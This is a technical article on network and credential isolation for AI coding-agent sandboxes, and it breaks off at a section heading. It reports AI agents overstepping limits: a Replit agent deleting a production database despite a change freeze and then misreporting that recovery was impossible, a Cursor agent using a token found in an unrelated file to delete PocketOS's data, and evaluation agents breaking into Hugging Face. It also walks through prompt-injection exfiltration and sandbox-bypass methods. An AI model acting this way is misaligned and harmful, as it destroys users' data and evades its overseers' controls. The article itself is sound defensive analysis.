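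A client can also get past the filter by declaring one destination and using another, a technique called domain fronting. One group of servers may host thousands of websites. The client sends the site's name twice, in the unencrypted part of the TLS handshake and in the Host header of the encrypted request. A filter that does not decrypt traffic can read only the name in the handshake. If the names differ and the server follows the Host header, the request can reach a site that is not on the allowlist.

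Many hosting companies reject requests with mismatched names, but Vercel's firewall doesn't by default. Anthropic's documentation describes the same limitation in Claude Code's built-in proxy. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can prevent the mismatch by overwriting the header with the approved name. The overwriting rule must cover every request to that domain, because Vercel's firewall leaves requests that don't match the rule unchanged. A developer who doesn't want to decrypt traffic can choose hosts whose servers carry nobody else's sites.

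The policy check and the proxy may also interpret the same host name differently, so the check can approve one host while the proxy connects to another. Tuttle lists this among recent sandbox bypasses. The general remedy is to interpret the name once, reject malformed names, and connect only to the host that passed the check.

### Reach through a shared service

All of these filters inspect the traffic that leaves the sandbox, but they do not control what an approved server does afterwards. In October 2026, Smalley reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's filtering that could let an agent leak data to an unapproved server through an approved one. As of 13 October there was no patch, and according to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to find one.

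Package mirrors are a more familiar example of the same problem. A mirror is a server, often inside a company's network, that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies so that sandboxes do not have to contact the registries themselves. The sandbox's allowlist can then contain a single internal host, which looks very restrictive, but that host needs internet access to fetch new packages.

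A sandbox can reach the hosts on its allowlist, any hosts that those will contact at the sandbox's request, and any further hosts contacted in turn. A package mirror that works as intended contacts only a handful of registries. If a flaw lets users choose the address that the mirror contacts, the sandbox can indirectly reach every host the mirror can reach. The sandbox's own filter would still record only connections to the mirror.

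Capital One's firewall created the same kind of indirect route when it relayed an intruder's requests to the metadata service. The most direct defence is to give the mirror its own default-deny filter that allows connections only to the registries. An attacker who takes full control of the mirror then cannot use it to reach the rest of the internet unless that filter also fails.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in an internal security evaluation in July 2026 reached the internet through a shared package service and used credentials they found online to break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but OpenAI concluded that this restriction was not enough when code could reach and exploit shared services with wider access.

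OpenAI is now limiting outbound connections from its research systems to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. The limits also cover routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk or untrusted work is not allowed direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached internet service that specific workflows need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that such work can still reach. It is adding controls to stop a sandbox or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

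High-risk work will also have two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of machines that runs it. How much the second layer adds depends on whether both can fail for the same reason. If each layer missed 1% of attacks and their failures were independent, about one attack in 10,000 would get past both. If every attack that defeated one layer also defeated the other, the rate would stay at one in 100.

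A shared package service can cause that kind of joint failure. If both layers list the service as an approved destination, neither will block a connection to it, and a flaw in the service could defeat both at once. So the restrictions on supporting services probably matter at least as much as the extra layer. They also matter for the cached internet service, which is also shared and connected to the internet. OpenAI says that research work outside the high-risk category may use the cached service only case by case, including for fetching live pages.

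## How data leaves through an approved host

The package service in OpenAI's evaluation gave agents a route to other hosts. An approved host can also receive stolen data itself if the attacker has an account there. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork could leak a user's files this way. Almost three months earlier, Anthropic had received a report of the same weakness in an older product.

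### The first report

The older product lets Claude write and run code during a chat. When Anthropic gave it network access, the default setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of domains. The first was api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's own API. Security researcher Johann Rehberger realised that an attacker could also have an Anthropic account, and described the resulting attack in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*.

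In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that Rehberger had prepared. Following instructions in the document, Claude saved the user's most recent chat to a file and uploaded it through the Files API, which stores files for Anthropic's customers. The upload used an API key from the document, so the file appeared in Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB.

The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused it repeatedly, partly because a key in plain text looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually found a version that Claude accepted. The network filter never checked the key, and Claude didn't refuse often enough to replace such a check.

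Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. According to Techzine's *Vulnerability in Claude enables data leak via prompt*, the company said it knew about the risk and that users should watch Claude and interrupt it if they saw suspicious activity. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic reversed its decision after Rehberger published the attack. On 30 October, the company told him that such reports were in scope and that it had closed his by mistake.

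### The Cowork demonstration

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, with the weakness still in place. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days later. In its demonstration, a user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a document disguised as a "skill", a file Claude follows to do a particular kind of work. The document contained instructions in text too small and pale for a person to see.

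When the user asked Cowork to analyze the folder, it followed the hidden instructions. It used the attacker's key to upload the largest file it could find to the attacker's Anthropic account, without asking the user for approval. The file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

That demonstration used Claude Haiku, which is weaker than Anthropic's top models. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious integration guide. These tests show that the leak was possible, but not how often an attack would succeed. Neither Rehberger nor PromptArmor reported a real victim.

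Anthropic had advised Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from it and to watch for signs of prompt injection. PromptArmor objected that Cowork was for people without technical training, and that Anthropic was also encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. Apostol (2026) reported on 16 January, in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and the way it interacts with the API.

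### Why the filter let the files through

Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, behind an egress proxy that filters by host name. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so api.anthropic.com was on the allowlist. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to an approved host, and there was no rule about whose account the request used.

The attack did not use the user's own credentials. Anthropic keeps them in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, and they stayed there throughout. The attack met all three conditions: the virtual machine could reach the API's host, the injected text supplied a credential, and the API allows anyone with a valid key to upload files to their own account.

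The theft would also have been hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic points out that when an injection makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call. In this case, the uploaded file was in the attacker's account, where the user could not see it.

Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which makes approval a much bigger decision. Someone who approves api.anthropic.com so that an agent can call a model also approves file storage for every Anthropic customer, along with any function Anthropic adds to that address later. A reviewer therefore has to consider what a stranger with an account could do at the host, as well as what the agent needs from it.

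### The repair

Anthropic repaired Cowork by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to its API. Each virtual machine receives its own session token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's other logins. The new proxy works as follows:

1. Code in the virtual machine sends a request to api.anthropic.com.
2. The proxy decrypts the request and reads the credential.
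3. If the credential is anything other than that machine's session token, the proxy rejects the request. An attacker's key fails here even though it is valid.
4. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address.
5. A request that passes both checks continues to the API.

Rehberger had made much the same suggestion in October, that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

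The check on headers closes a different route, in which Anthropic's server fetches a web address that contains stolen data. The sandbox's allowlist doesn't apply to that connection, and the session token wouldn't prevent it because the request would come from the right account. Anthropic's chat product has a similar problem with its web-fetching tool, so the tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a hole that Ayush Paul found in that protection.

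Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because, it says, a request's origin can be determined only there. The API cannot distinguish a request that Cowork sends with an attacker's key from one that the attacker sends from their own computer.

This placement assumes that code in the virtual machine cannot tamper with the proxy. That is reasonable while the code runs as an ordinary user, because the operating system stops it from changing other users' programs or the network settings. Code that gained root access (full administrative control) could probably turn off the proxy or bypass it. The outer filter would still approve api.anthropic.com, so the original leak could happen again.

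Anthropic acknowledges this kind of limit in general terms. Of the six main isolation mechanisms it lists for Cowork's virtual machine, only the two that operate outside the machine's own operating system would survive an agent gaining root. A proxy inside the machine seems to have the same weakness as the other four.

Anthropic's reasoning explains why its servers could not make the check alone, but it is a less convincing reason to keep the proxy inside the virtual machine. Software elsewhere on the user's computer could presumably hold a copy of the session token and make the same comparison. Docker and Vercel run their proxies outside the sandbox. An outside proxy would still have to decrypt the traffic, but root access in the virtual machine would not be enough to disable it.

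### Hosts where anyone can open an account

The same leak is possible through any approved host where a stranger can open an account and store data. Code hosts, storage services and package registries all qualify, and agents often need them. Rehberger warned that other domains on Claude's default list might allow similar attacks.

Storage services are an old example. A company can connect its private AWS network directly to S3 without giving the network general internet access. Wittig (2021), in *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?*, points out that this connection reaches every customer's storage folders by default, so anyone on the private network could copy the company's data into a stranger's folder.

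An attacker may not need to supply a key. The Record described an incident in which Claude registered its own account on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and published a malicious package there. An agent that can create an account can also store data in it, although the attacker would need a way to find the data.

For the bug fix, this matters most at GitHub and the package registry. Four remedies are available, and each one checks something different.

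### Restricting paths and methods

A proxy that decrypts traffic can limit the agent to the functions it needs. On Cloudflare's platform, for example, developers can write a handler that runs outside the sandbox and changes or cancels any request to a given host. For the bug fix, the proxy could let the agent write only to the private repository's paths and restrict the registry to downloads. An attempt to copy the code into another repository would then fail, whichever token the agent used.

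Blocking only the Files API would have stopped the Cowork demonstration, but Rehberger had first considered leaking data through the ordinary chat API, which an agent needs to work. A rule that filters by path can't separate the user's chat requests from requests made with an attacker's key, because both go to the same path.

Some services also put many functions behind a single path. GitHub's GraphQL API receives every operation at one address, and the request body contains the operation, so the proxy would have to interpret the body or block that API completely. Someone also has to update the rules as services change.

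### Fixing the permitted account

The Cowork repair checks the account at the proxy. Companies have long used another method to control employees' use of personal accounts. The proxy adds a header that lists the permitted accounts, and the host enforces that list. These headers are usually called tenant restrictions, because a tenant is one customer's separate area of a shared service.

Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* explains that ordinary web filtering can't separate an employee's work account from a personal one, because both use the same addresses. To block personal accounts, the employer's proxy decrypts traffic to Google and adds a header listing the employer's domains. Google then refuses sign-ins from accounts outside those domains. The header does not stop anonymous requests to services that don't require a login, such as Search and YouTube.

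Microsoft's check at sign-in does not stop an attacker who puts a token in injected text. The attacker has already signed in somewhere else, so the sandbox never contacts the sign-in page. Bley (2024), a product manager at Microsoft, acknowledges that imported tokens can get around the header that a company's proxy adds. Microsoft therefore offers a second check on requests for data. It covers Microsoft Graph, the API for much of the data in Microsoft's office products, but third-party applications that use Microsoft accounts get only the check at sign-in.

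GitHub's header applies to tokens as well as sign-ins. GitHub rejects any request through the company's proxy that carries a personal access token from an outside account. The header, announced in September 2025 (*Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available*), works only for companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts. It does not cover SSH connections or the Codespaces development service, which GitHub advises companies to block separately. Anonymous users can still read public repositories.

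Anthropic has a similar header, which would have stopped the Cowork leak if a proxy had added it to the traffic. According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, the API refuses any API key or login token whose organisation the header does not list. The feature is for business customers. It does not distinguish between people within an organisation, so the upload would still go through if the attacker had a key from the same organisation.

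Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) shows that by September 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed such headers for ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub. A sandbox developer could therefore use an existing feature at several of the hosts that coding agents contact most.

Code inside a sandbox can write its own versions of these headers. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, written for government customers, tells administrators to remove any such header that arrives from the client before adding their own. If the proxy only appends a header, the server may receive two lists, and the request either fails or escapes the restriction, depending on how the proxy combines them. Ordinary traffic works normally in both cases, so the mistake is easy to miss. A request with no header faces no restriction, so all traffic has to pass through the proxy.

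On AWS, a company can attach a policy to its private network connection that accepts only identities from its own organisation. AWS designed this to stop developers from using personal credentials to move company data into their own storage, and agents pose the same problem. Companies often have to make exceptions, such as for upload links signed with a business partner's identity. Each exception should name the partner's account and storage folder, or it could also let an attacker's links through.

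Some GitHub customers don't need the header, because they have their own subdomain of GHE.com and a host-name filter is enough.

### The owner of the destination

Checking which account sends data does not restrict where the data goes. An attacker can create a storage folder and give the victim's account permission to write to it. The agent then uploads the files with the user's own credential, so the upload passes the account check. AWS warns that a company's own identities can move data to an outside folder this way. Data Center Knowledge's *Multi-Tenant and Cross-Tenant Threats in Google Cloud and Beyond* makes the same point about tenant restrictions in general.

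Google Cloud added a second header for this case in 2023. *Introducing Organization Restrictions, a new way to keep threat actors out* (Stingaciu and Nandigam, 2023) describes an attacker who sets up a rogue organisation and grants a company's employees access to it. The company's proxy adds a header that lists the organisations whose resources a request may use, and Google Cloud refuses requests for anything else, even if the employee has valid permission to write to the rogue organisation.

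Some destinations accept uploads from anyone. Praetorian's *Cloud Data Exfiltration via GCP Storage Buckets and How to Prevent It* notes that an attacker can open a storage bucket to the public, so an upload needs no credential. A control that checks only credentials may then have no credential to reject, but a control that checks who owns the bucket still works.

Less obvious functions can also carry data. Tracebit's *Breaching the data perimeter* describes how AWS's logging service could once have carried data out of an environment that used all of AWS's account and resource limits. AWS has since fixed the flaw, but it shows why the number of functions at an approved host matters.

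### Discarding credentials from the sandbox

A proxy can also replace whatever credential the sandbox sends with the correct one. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the developer's computer that overwrites the authentication header before forwarding a request. Vercel's firewall replaces any header that has the same name as one it adds, which Vercel says prevents code in the sandbox from substituting its own credentials. With such a proxy in front of Anthropic's API, the Cowork upload would have gone to the user's own account, where the attacker could not read it.

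The protection covers only hosts for which the proxy has a credential. Docker's built-in list is mostly model companies and coding tools, plus GitHub, and includes no package registry. If the agent tried to publish a package with an attacker's token, Docker's proxy would probably forward the token unchanged. The developer could prevent publishing by allowing only downloads from the registry.

Docker's proxy adds credentials only to HTTPS requests, and it doesn't remove credentials that the client supplies over unencrypted HTTP. Anthropic's API accepts both API keys and OAuth login tokens, so a proxy should remove both kinds from the client's request before adding its own credential.

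When the proxy replaces credentials, an injected request that arrives with no credential, or a useless one, is sent on with the developer's full authority. The Cowork repair avoids this by rejecting such a request.

### Using a private mirror

If the agent only reads from a host, the developer can replace the public service with a private copy. During the bug fix, the agent could install packages from a company mirror that doesn't allow publishing. The attacker's registry token would then be useless, because the sandbox couldn't contact the registry that accepts it. GitHub similarly says that its own domains that only provide data need no account restriction.

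A mirror still delivers malicious packages unless someone screens them. If it downloads packages on request, it also passes the requested names to the public registry. Outsiders can't normally read the registry's logs, so this is a poor way to steal source code, but public download counts could reveal a little information. A mirror that holds only packages the company has approved avoids this leak. The mirror's own network access remains a risk, as OpenAI's evaluation showed. Mirrors also can't replace the code host or the model API, because the agent has to send data to both.

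### Public places in the user's own account

The table compares three of the remedies against four ways of leaking the private source code. The path rule allows writing to one private repository at the code host and one private folder at a storage service.

| Leak | Path rule | Account check | Credential replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to the attacker's repository with the attacker's token | Blocked | Blocked | Fails if the developer's token can't write there |
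| Issue in the attacker's public repository with the developer's token | Blocked | Gets through | Gets through |
| Comment in the developer's own public repository | Blocked | Gets through | Gets through |
| Anonymous upload to a storage folder that anyone can write to | Blocked | Depends on the host | Gets through if the added credential can write there |

The comment in the developer's own repository is the hardest to recognise as theft. Any reasonable allowlist would include the host, the account and the repository, and coding agents normally post comments as part of their work. The data leaks only because strangers can read the page. Checking who owns the destination would not help either, since the developer owns it.

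The path rule does well in the table only because the repository is private. If the bug were in an open-source project, the agent would have to deliver the fix by writing to a public repository, where anyone could read whatever it wrote. The developer could then keep private files out of the sandbox, or have the agent prepare the change and then review it themselves before publishing it.

Private storage can become public in a similar way. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login. Willison (2026) explains that a successful prompt injection could leak these links to an attacker, who could then download the files. The files leave the user's account only when the attacker opens the link from their own machine. A proxy could block the request that creates the link, but only if the developer knew about that function and wrote rules that didn't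 allow it.

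## What goes wrong when credentials are inside the sandbox

In the Cowork leak, the user's own credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, so the attacker got files but no control over the user's accounts. Many coding agents have access to real credentials, which makes two more kinds of harm possible.

A credential inside the sandbox can be stolen or misused. In theft, the credential leaves the sandbox and someone uses it elsewhere, as when an injected instruction makes the agent send the developer's GitHub token to a stranger. In misuse, the agent itself uses the credential from inside the sandbox to damage a system it is allowed to contact. This can happen without an attacker, for example if the agent deletes the wrong branch with that token.

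An outbound filter can block some token thefts, but not misuse at an approved host. Shutting down the sandbox ends misuse at once, but after a theft the developer has to revoke the token.

### Where credentials sit

| Place | How a credential gets there | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The developer or the platform sets them when a program starts | That program and, by default, every program it starts |
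| Configuration files | The developer or a tool saves a key in a file such as `.env` | Any program with permission to read the file |
| Mounted home directory | The sandbox shares the user's home folder, including SSH keys and cloud logins | Any program that can read the shared folder |
| Process memory | A program loads the credential in order to use it | That program, and others if the operating system lets them inspect it |
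| Logs | A command or its output contains the credential | Anyone who can open the log, even months later |
| The model's context | The agent opens a file or prints a variable that contains the credential | The model, and the company that runs it |

Developers often keep production credentials on their own machines. According to the blog eve.gd (2026), a `.env` file is the most common way to configure a program during development. Ideally it would hold only test credentials, but smaller services often have no test mode. The security firm SRLabs warns that listing an AI application's environment variables just once can expose systems well beyond the application.

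Coding agents have also created new places for credentials to collect. Radware's *The New .env* reports API keys and database passwords in the instruction files that developers write for their agents and publish with their code. In two-thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. A blogger at ironPeak committed the file where Claude Code saves the commands a user has approved to a repository, then found database passwords and API keys in it. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) examined 14 AI tools and found that many store their own login credentials in plain text at predictable places in the home directory.

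Some copies of a credential are harder to notice, and deleting the original file doesn't remove them. Knostic reported that Claude Code silently loaded `.env` files into memory, where a harmless-looking command could print their contents. Prismor found keys in the session logs that agents keep on developers' machines. When an agent opens a `.env` file, the harness sends the contents to the model's provider along with the rest of the conversation, so a copy leaves the machine even without an attack.

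Several of these reports come from companies that sell security products. They are good evidence that credentials end up in these places, but they don't show how often anyone steals them.

### One prompt, 25 runs

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote. To steal them, an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. With those tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions and give them work.

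In the company's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out an employee's Amazon cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, which shows how easily the first step can succeed. The model-level defences detected nothing unusual because the request came from the user.

Anthropic points out that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. A smarter model might detect that setup work rarely involves uploading a credentials file, but it would have to refuse what looks like a clear request from its user.

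All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show that this prompt worked reliably (the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to almost 100%), but not how often other phishing attempts would work. Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the runs used.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's operating-system sandbox by default lets commands read files outside the project but denies them network access. With those defaults, the network limit would have been the only barrier to this theft. A developer can add a second barrier by also blocking access to the folder that holds the cloud credentials, without interfering with a job like the bug fix, which doesn't involve Amazon's cloud.

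After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack, and the team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### An audit and two penetration tests

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports an audit of nine agents used at a healthcare technology company. Each agent had its own virtual machine and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. On 11 March 2026, an auditing agent with access to all nine machines searched startup files, command histories and configuration files for exposed secrets, and checked who could read them.

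Three of the nine machines had high-severity findings, four in total. The first machine had 12 credentials in a startup file, including a GitHub token and Amazon credentials. It also had a configuration file that every account on the machine could read, as did the second machine. The third had an Amazon key in its startup file. The other six had no findings above low severity.

The company fixed all four problems that day, but the fixes were limited. Restricting a configuration file to its owner keeps out other accounts on the machine, but probably not the agent, which needs the file to work. The company also backed up the startup files before removing the keys, so the backups presumably still contained them. Stray `.env` files on two of the three machines remained an open problem.

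The paper measures credential exposure on nine machines at one company, which is too small a sample to show how common such exposure is. It reports no theft. It describes a 90-day deployment, although its dated stages cover only about five weeks. Maiti, an executive at Commure, also founded a security firm.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two penetration tests that IBM researchers carried out on proprietary products in 2025. In a penetration test, a team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

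The first product diagnoses bugs on GitHub and suggests fixes. A stranger could hide instructions in a bug report, though a repository owner had to tag the report before the product would read it. The product compared each command with lists of approved and forbidden text, but did not check whether an approved program could start another one. The testers got their own code running in the container and connected it to an outside server. The container already had access to cloud storage with copies of other repositories, so the testers could reach private code without stealing a password.

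The second product lets users build their own chatbots. Its container had no limit on outbound connections. Inside, the testers found security certificates, the addresses of internal services and files left over from earlier runs, which could have exposed one user's data to another.

Eykholt and colleagues also asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The first team said that a user who tags a bug report consents to everything the agent then does. The team had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal machine.

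One group of testers ran the penetration tests on two systems and reported no success rates. For the first test, the team had the source code and worked on a separate copy of the product, although it says an outsider could have learned much the same by trial and error. The tests found open routes out but reported few actual keys. The audit found working keys but no theft, and neither study shows the whole path from an exposed key to a damaged system.

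### From a bug report to an unauthorised release

The strongest public evidence of that path comes from Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, it set up an agent running Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that this agent could read the company's code but not change it. However, the agent's job and the nightly job that published new versions shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse. The nightly job used files from the cache without checking them, so someone who hijacked the agent's job could run code in the nightly job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

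The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but got no answer. After Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) made the weakness public on 9 February, Cline removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. A management page then showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had finished. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous claim that the credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

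On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed OpenClaw on users' machines and was available for about eight hours. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged, but someone could have used the same token to publish malware. Cline had shut down the vulnerable job eight days earlier, but the token had already been stolen and still worked.

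The intruder probably got in through prompt injection, but nobody has proved it. Claude ran Khan's code in every test, but those tests used a copy of Cline's repository and, as Khan later stressed in a note in the AI Incident Database, did not touch the original. Public GitHub records in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* show a different account opening and closing test reports in Cline's own repository on 31 January, and Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job over the next few days. Khan called the bug-sorting agent the most obvious route but said the intruder's starting point was unclear. Cline has explained how an injection could have exposed the token but has not shown that this intruder used one.

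An allowlist on the nightly job might have stopped the token from leaving if the intruder had no account at an approved host. It could not have blocked the later release, which the intruder could publish from any machine. Cline published a clean version the same day, but affected users had to remove OpenClaw themselves. The company has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens.

Demonstrations also show that prompt injection can lead to wide access. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes one in which researchers at Zenity Labs injected a prompt into one agent on Amazon's AgentCore platform. Because the default role was too broad, they could use that agent's cloud credentials to take over every other agent in the same account and region.

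### Replit: a credential the task needed

The best-known cases of misuse were mistakes that involved no attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application on Replit, a service where an agent writes and runs the code. By SaaStr's account, after nine days the agent deleted the production database when its queries came back empty, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

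Neither side has named the credential, but it was presumably the application's ordinary database login. Replit's *Database* says that applications keep this login in an environment variable and that development and production shared one database under the older system. A login the agent needed for everyday testing could therefore also delete live data.

An allowlist would not have helped, because the agent had to contact the database to do its job. Hiding the login from the agent would not have helped much either, because any service that added the login to the agent's requests would have done so for the destructive ones too.

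The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and production.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and has access only to a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because when a user publishes the application, Replit applies the agent's structural changes, including deleted columns, to the production database. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for approval, so this safeguard depends on a person reading the warning.

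Replit also changed the development login so that it works only from inside the application. Under the older system, anyone who obtained the login could open the database from any machine. The change reduces the harm from theft but would not have prevented the deletion on its own, because the agent was already inside the application.

### PocketOS: a credential the agent found

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The next day, the company's founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane says that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential error. The agent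 decided to fix the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

To do that, the agent looked for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. A single request took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

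In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token was long-lived, was stored on the user's disk and gave access to the entire account. Users had 48 hours to undo such a deletion on Railway's website, but the API carried it out immediately. The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS had a safer option. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the steps for creating a token did not make that option obvious.

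Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

An allowlist would probably not have prevented the deletion, because the staging environment was also hosted at Railway. Keeping the agent away from unrelated files would have prevented it, because the agent would not have found the token and Railway would have refused the request without it. An agent in Anthropic's incident log did much the same when it searched for other tokens after a login error. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also used credentials they had found, which explains the title of KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026).

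This is the main difference from Replit, where the task required the dangerous credential. Amazon's Kiro incident seems closer to Replit, because the agent was repairing the same environment that it deleted. Keeping unneeded credentials out of the sandbox would have saved PocketOS's database. The other two cases needed a credential that permitted less, or a separate system for the agent to work on. All three cases became public because they were dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause such damage.

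### What came back

PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, and Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. Railway has also changed its API so customers can undo a deletion within 48 hours.

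That rescue depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a live database asked for the same help. The customer was told that the two situations were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted an entire volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot when that happens. The Replit agent's commands ran inside the database, so a similar safeguard might not have covered them.

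## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

PocketOS lost its database through a token stored in a file that the agent could read. A token with fewer permissions would have limited the damage, and Anthropic considered this approach for Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. But limiting a token's permissions requires guessing what Claude cannot do with the access that remains, and Anthropic expected such guesses to go out of date as Claude improved. It instead moved the tokens where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

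Developers keep credentials outside the sandbox in three main ways. They can remove secrets from the sandbox before the agent starts, attach access to a resource such as a repository, or use a credential broker, which adds the real secret to each request after it leaves the sandbox.

### Removing secrets before the agent starts

The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available only during setup, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Setup scripts run first, with network access and any secrets the developer has configured. The platform then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the developer has turned on internet access. For the bug fix, a setup script could use a password to download the company's private packages, and the password would be gone by the time the agent read the malicious bug report.

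The setup script uses the real secret directly, so this method works with any protocol and any kind of login, but it suits only secrets that the agent itself doesn't need. For example, the agent can't open a pull request with a token that the platform has already removed, so something outside the sandbox has to deliver the work. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a research system that can do this without giving the agent a GitHub token. The agent's edits leave the sandbox as a patch (a file that lists the changes), and a program on the host applies the patch to the developer's copy of the code.

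Setup scripts can also leave copies of secrets behind. If a package manager saves its password in a settings file, removing the original secret may not remove that copy. A malicious package that runs code during installation could also steal the secrets, because they are still present at that point.

### Attaching access to a repository

A developer who starts a Managed Agents session can name a GitHub repository and supply a token for it. Anthropic's system uses the token to copy the repository into the sandbox before the agent starts. It also sets up the copy's "remote", the saved address Git uses to fetch and send changes. The agent can then run ordinary `git pull` and `git push` commands without handling the token.

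Whether code in the sandbox can read the token depends on how the remote uses it. Git allows a token in the remote's address, which it stores in a plain-text settings file. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki understood Anthropic's design to store the token this way, but also concluded that code in the sandbox could not reach any credentials. These claims conflict, because any program that can read the repository's settings could read a token stored there.

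*Managed Agents*, a technical guide that appears to come from Anthropic, says instead that the token never enters the container. Git commands and GitHub API calls for the attached repository go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's public documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, says only that the token is for cloning and pushing and that API responses never include it. The guide's account is the most detailed and fits Anthropic's stated aim, so code in the sandbox probably can't read the token. A developer who needs to be certain could attach a repository with a disposable token and inspect the remote from inside the container.

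If the guide is right, attaching a repository is a form of brokering with a simpler interface, in which the developer chooses a repository and the platform handles the rest. A session's repositories can't change, but the developer can replace a token while the session is running.

Claude Code on the web, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, uses a proxy that also checks the agent's Git operations. Inside the sandbox, Git logs in to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks the credential, the repository and the branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. According to Anthropic, the branch check ensures that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. A hijacked agent could still push bad code to that branch, but it could not overwrite the main version or send the code to an attacker's repository.

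The proxy can make these checks because Anthropic built it to interpret Git's messages. It handles only Git, so other tools need a more general broker. Even the bug fix needs such a broker on Managed Agents, because opening a pull request there goes through GitHub's MCP server and uses a separate credential.

### One request through a broker

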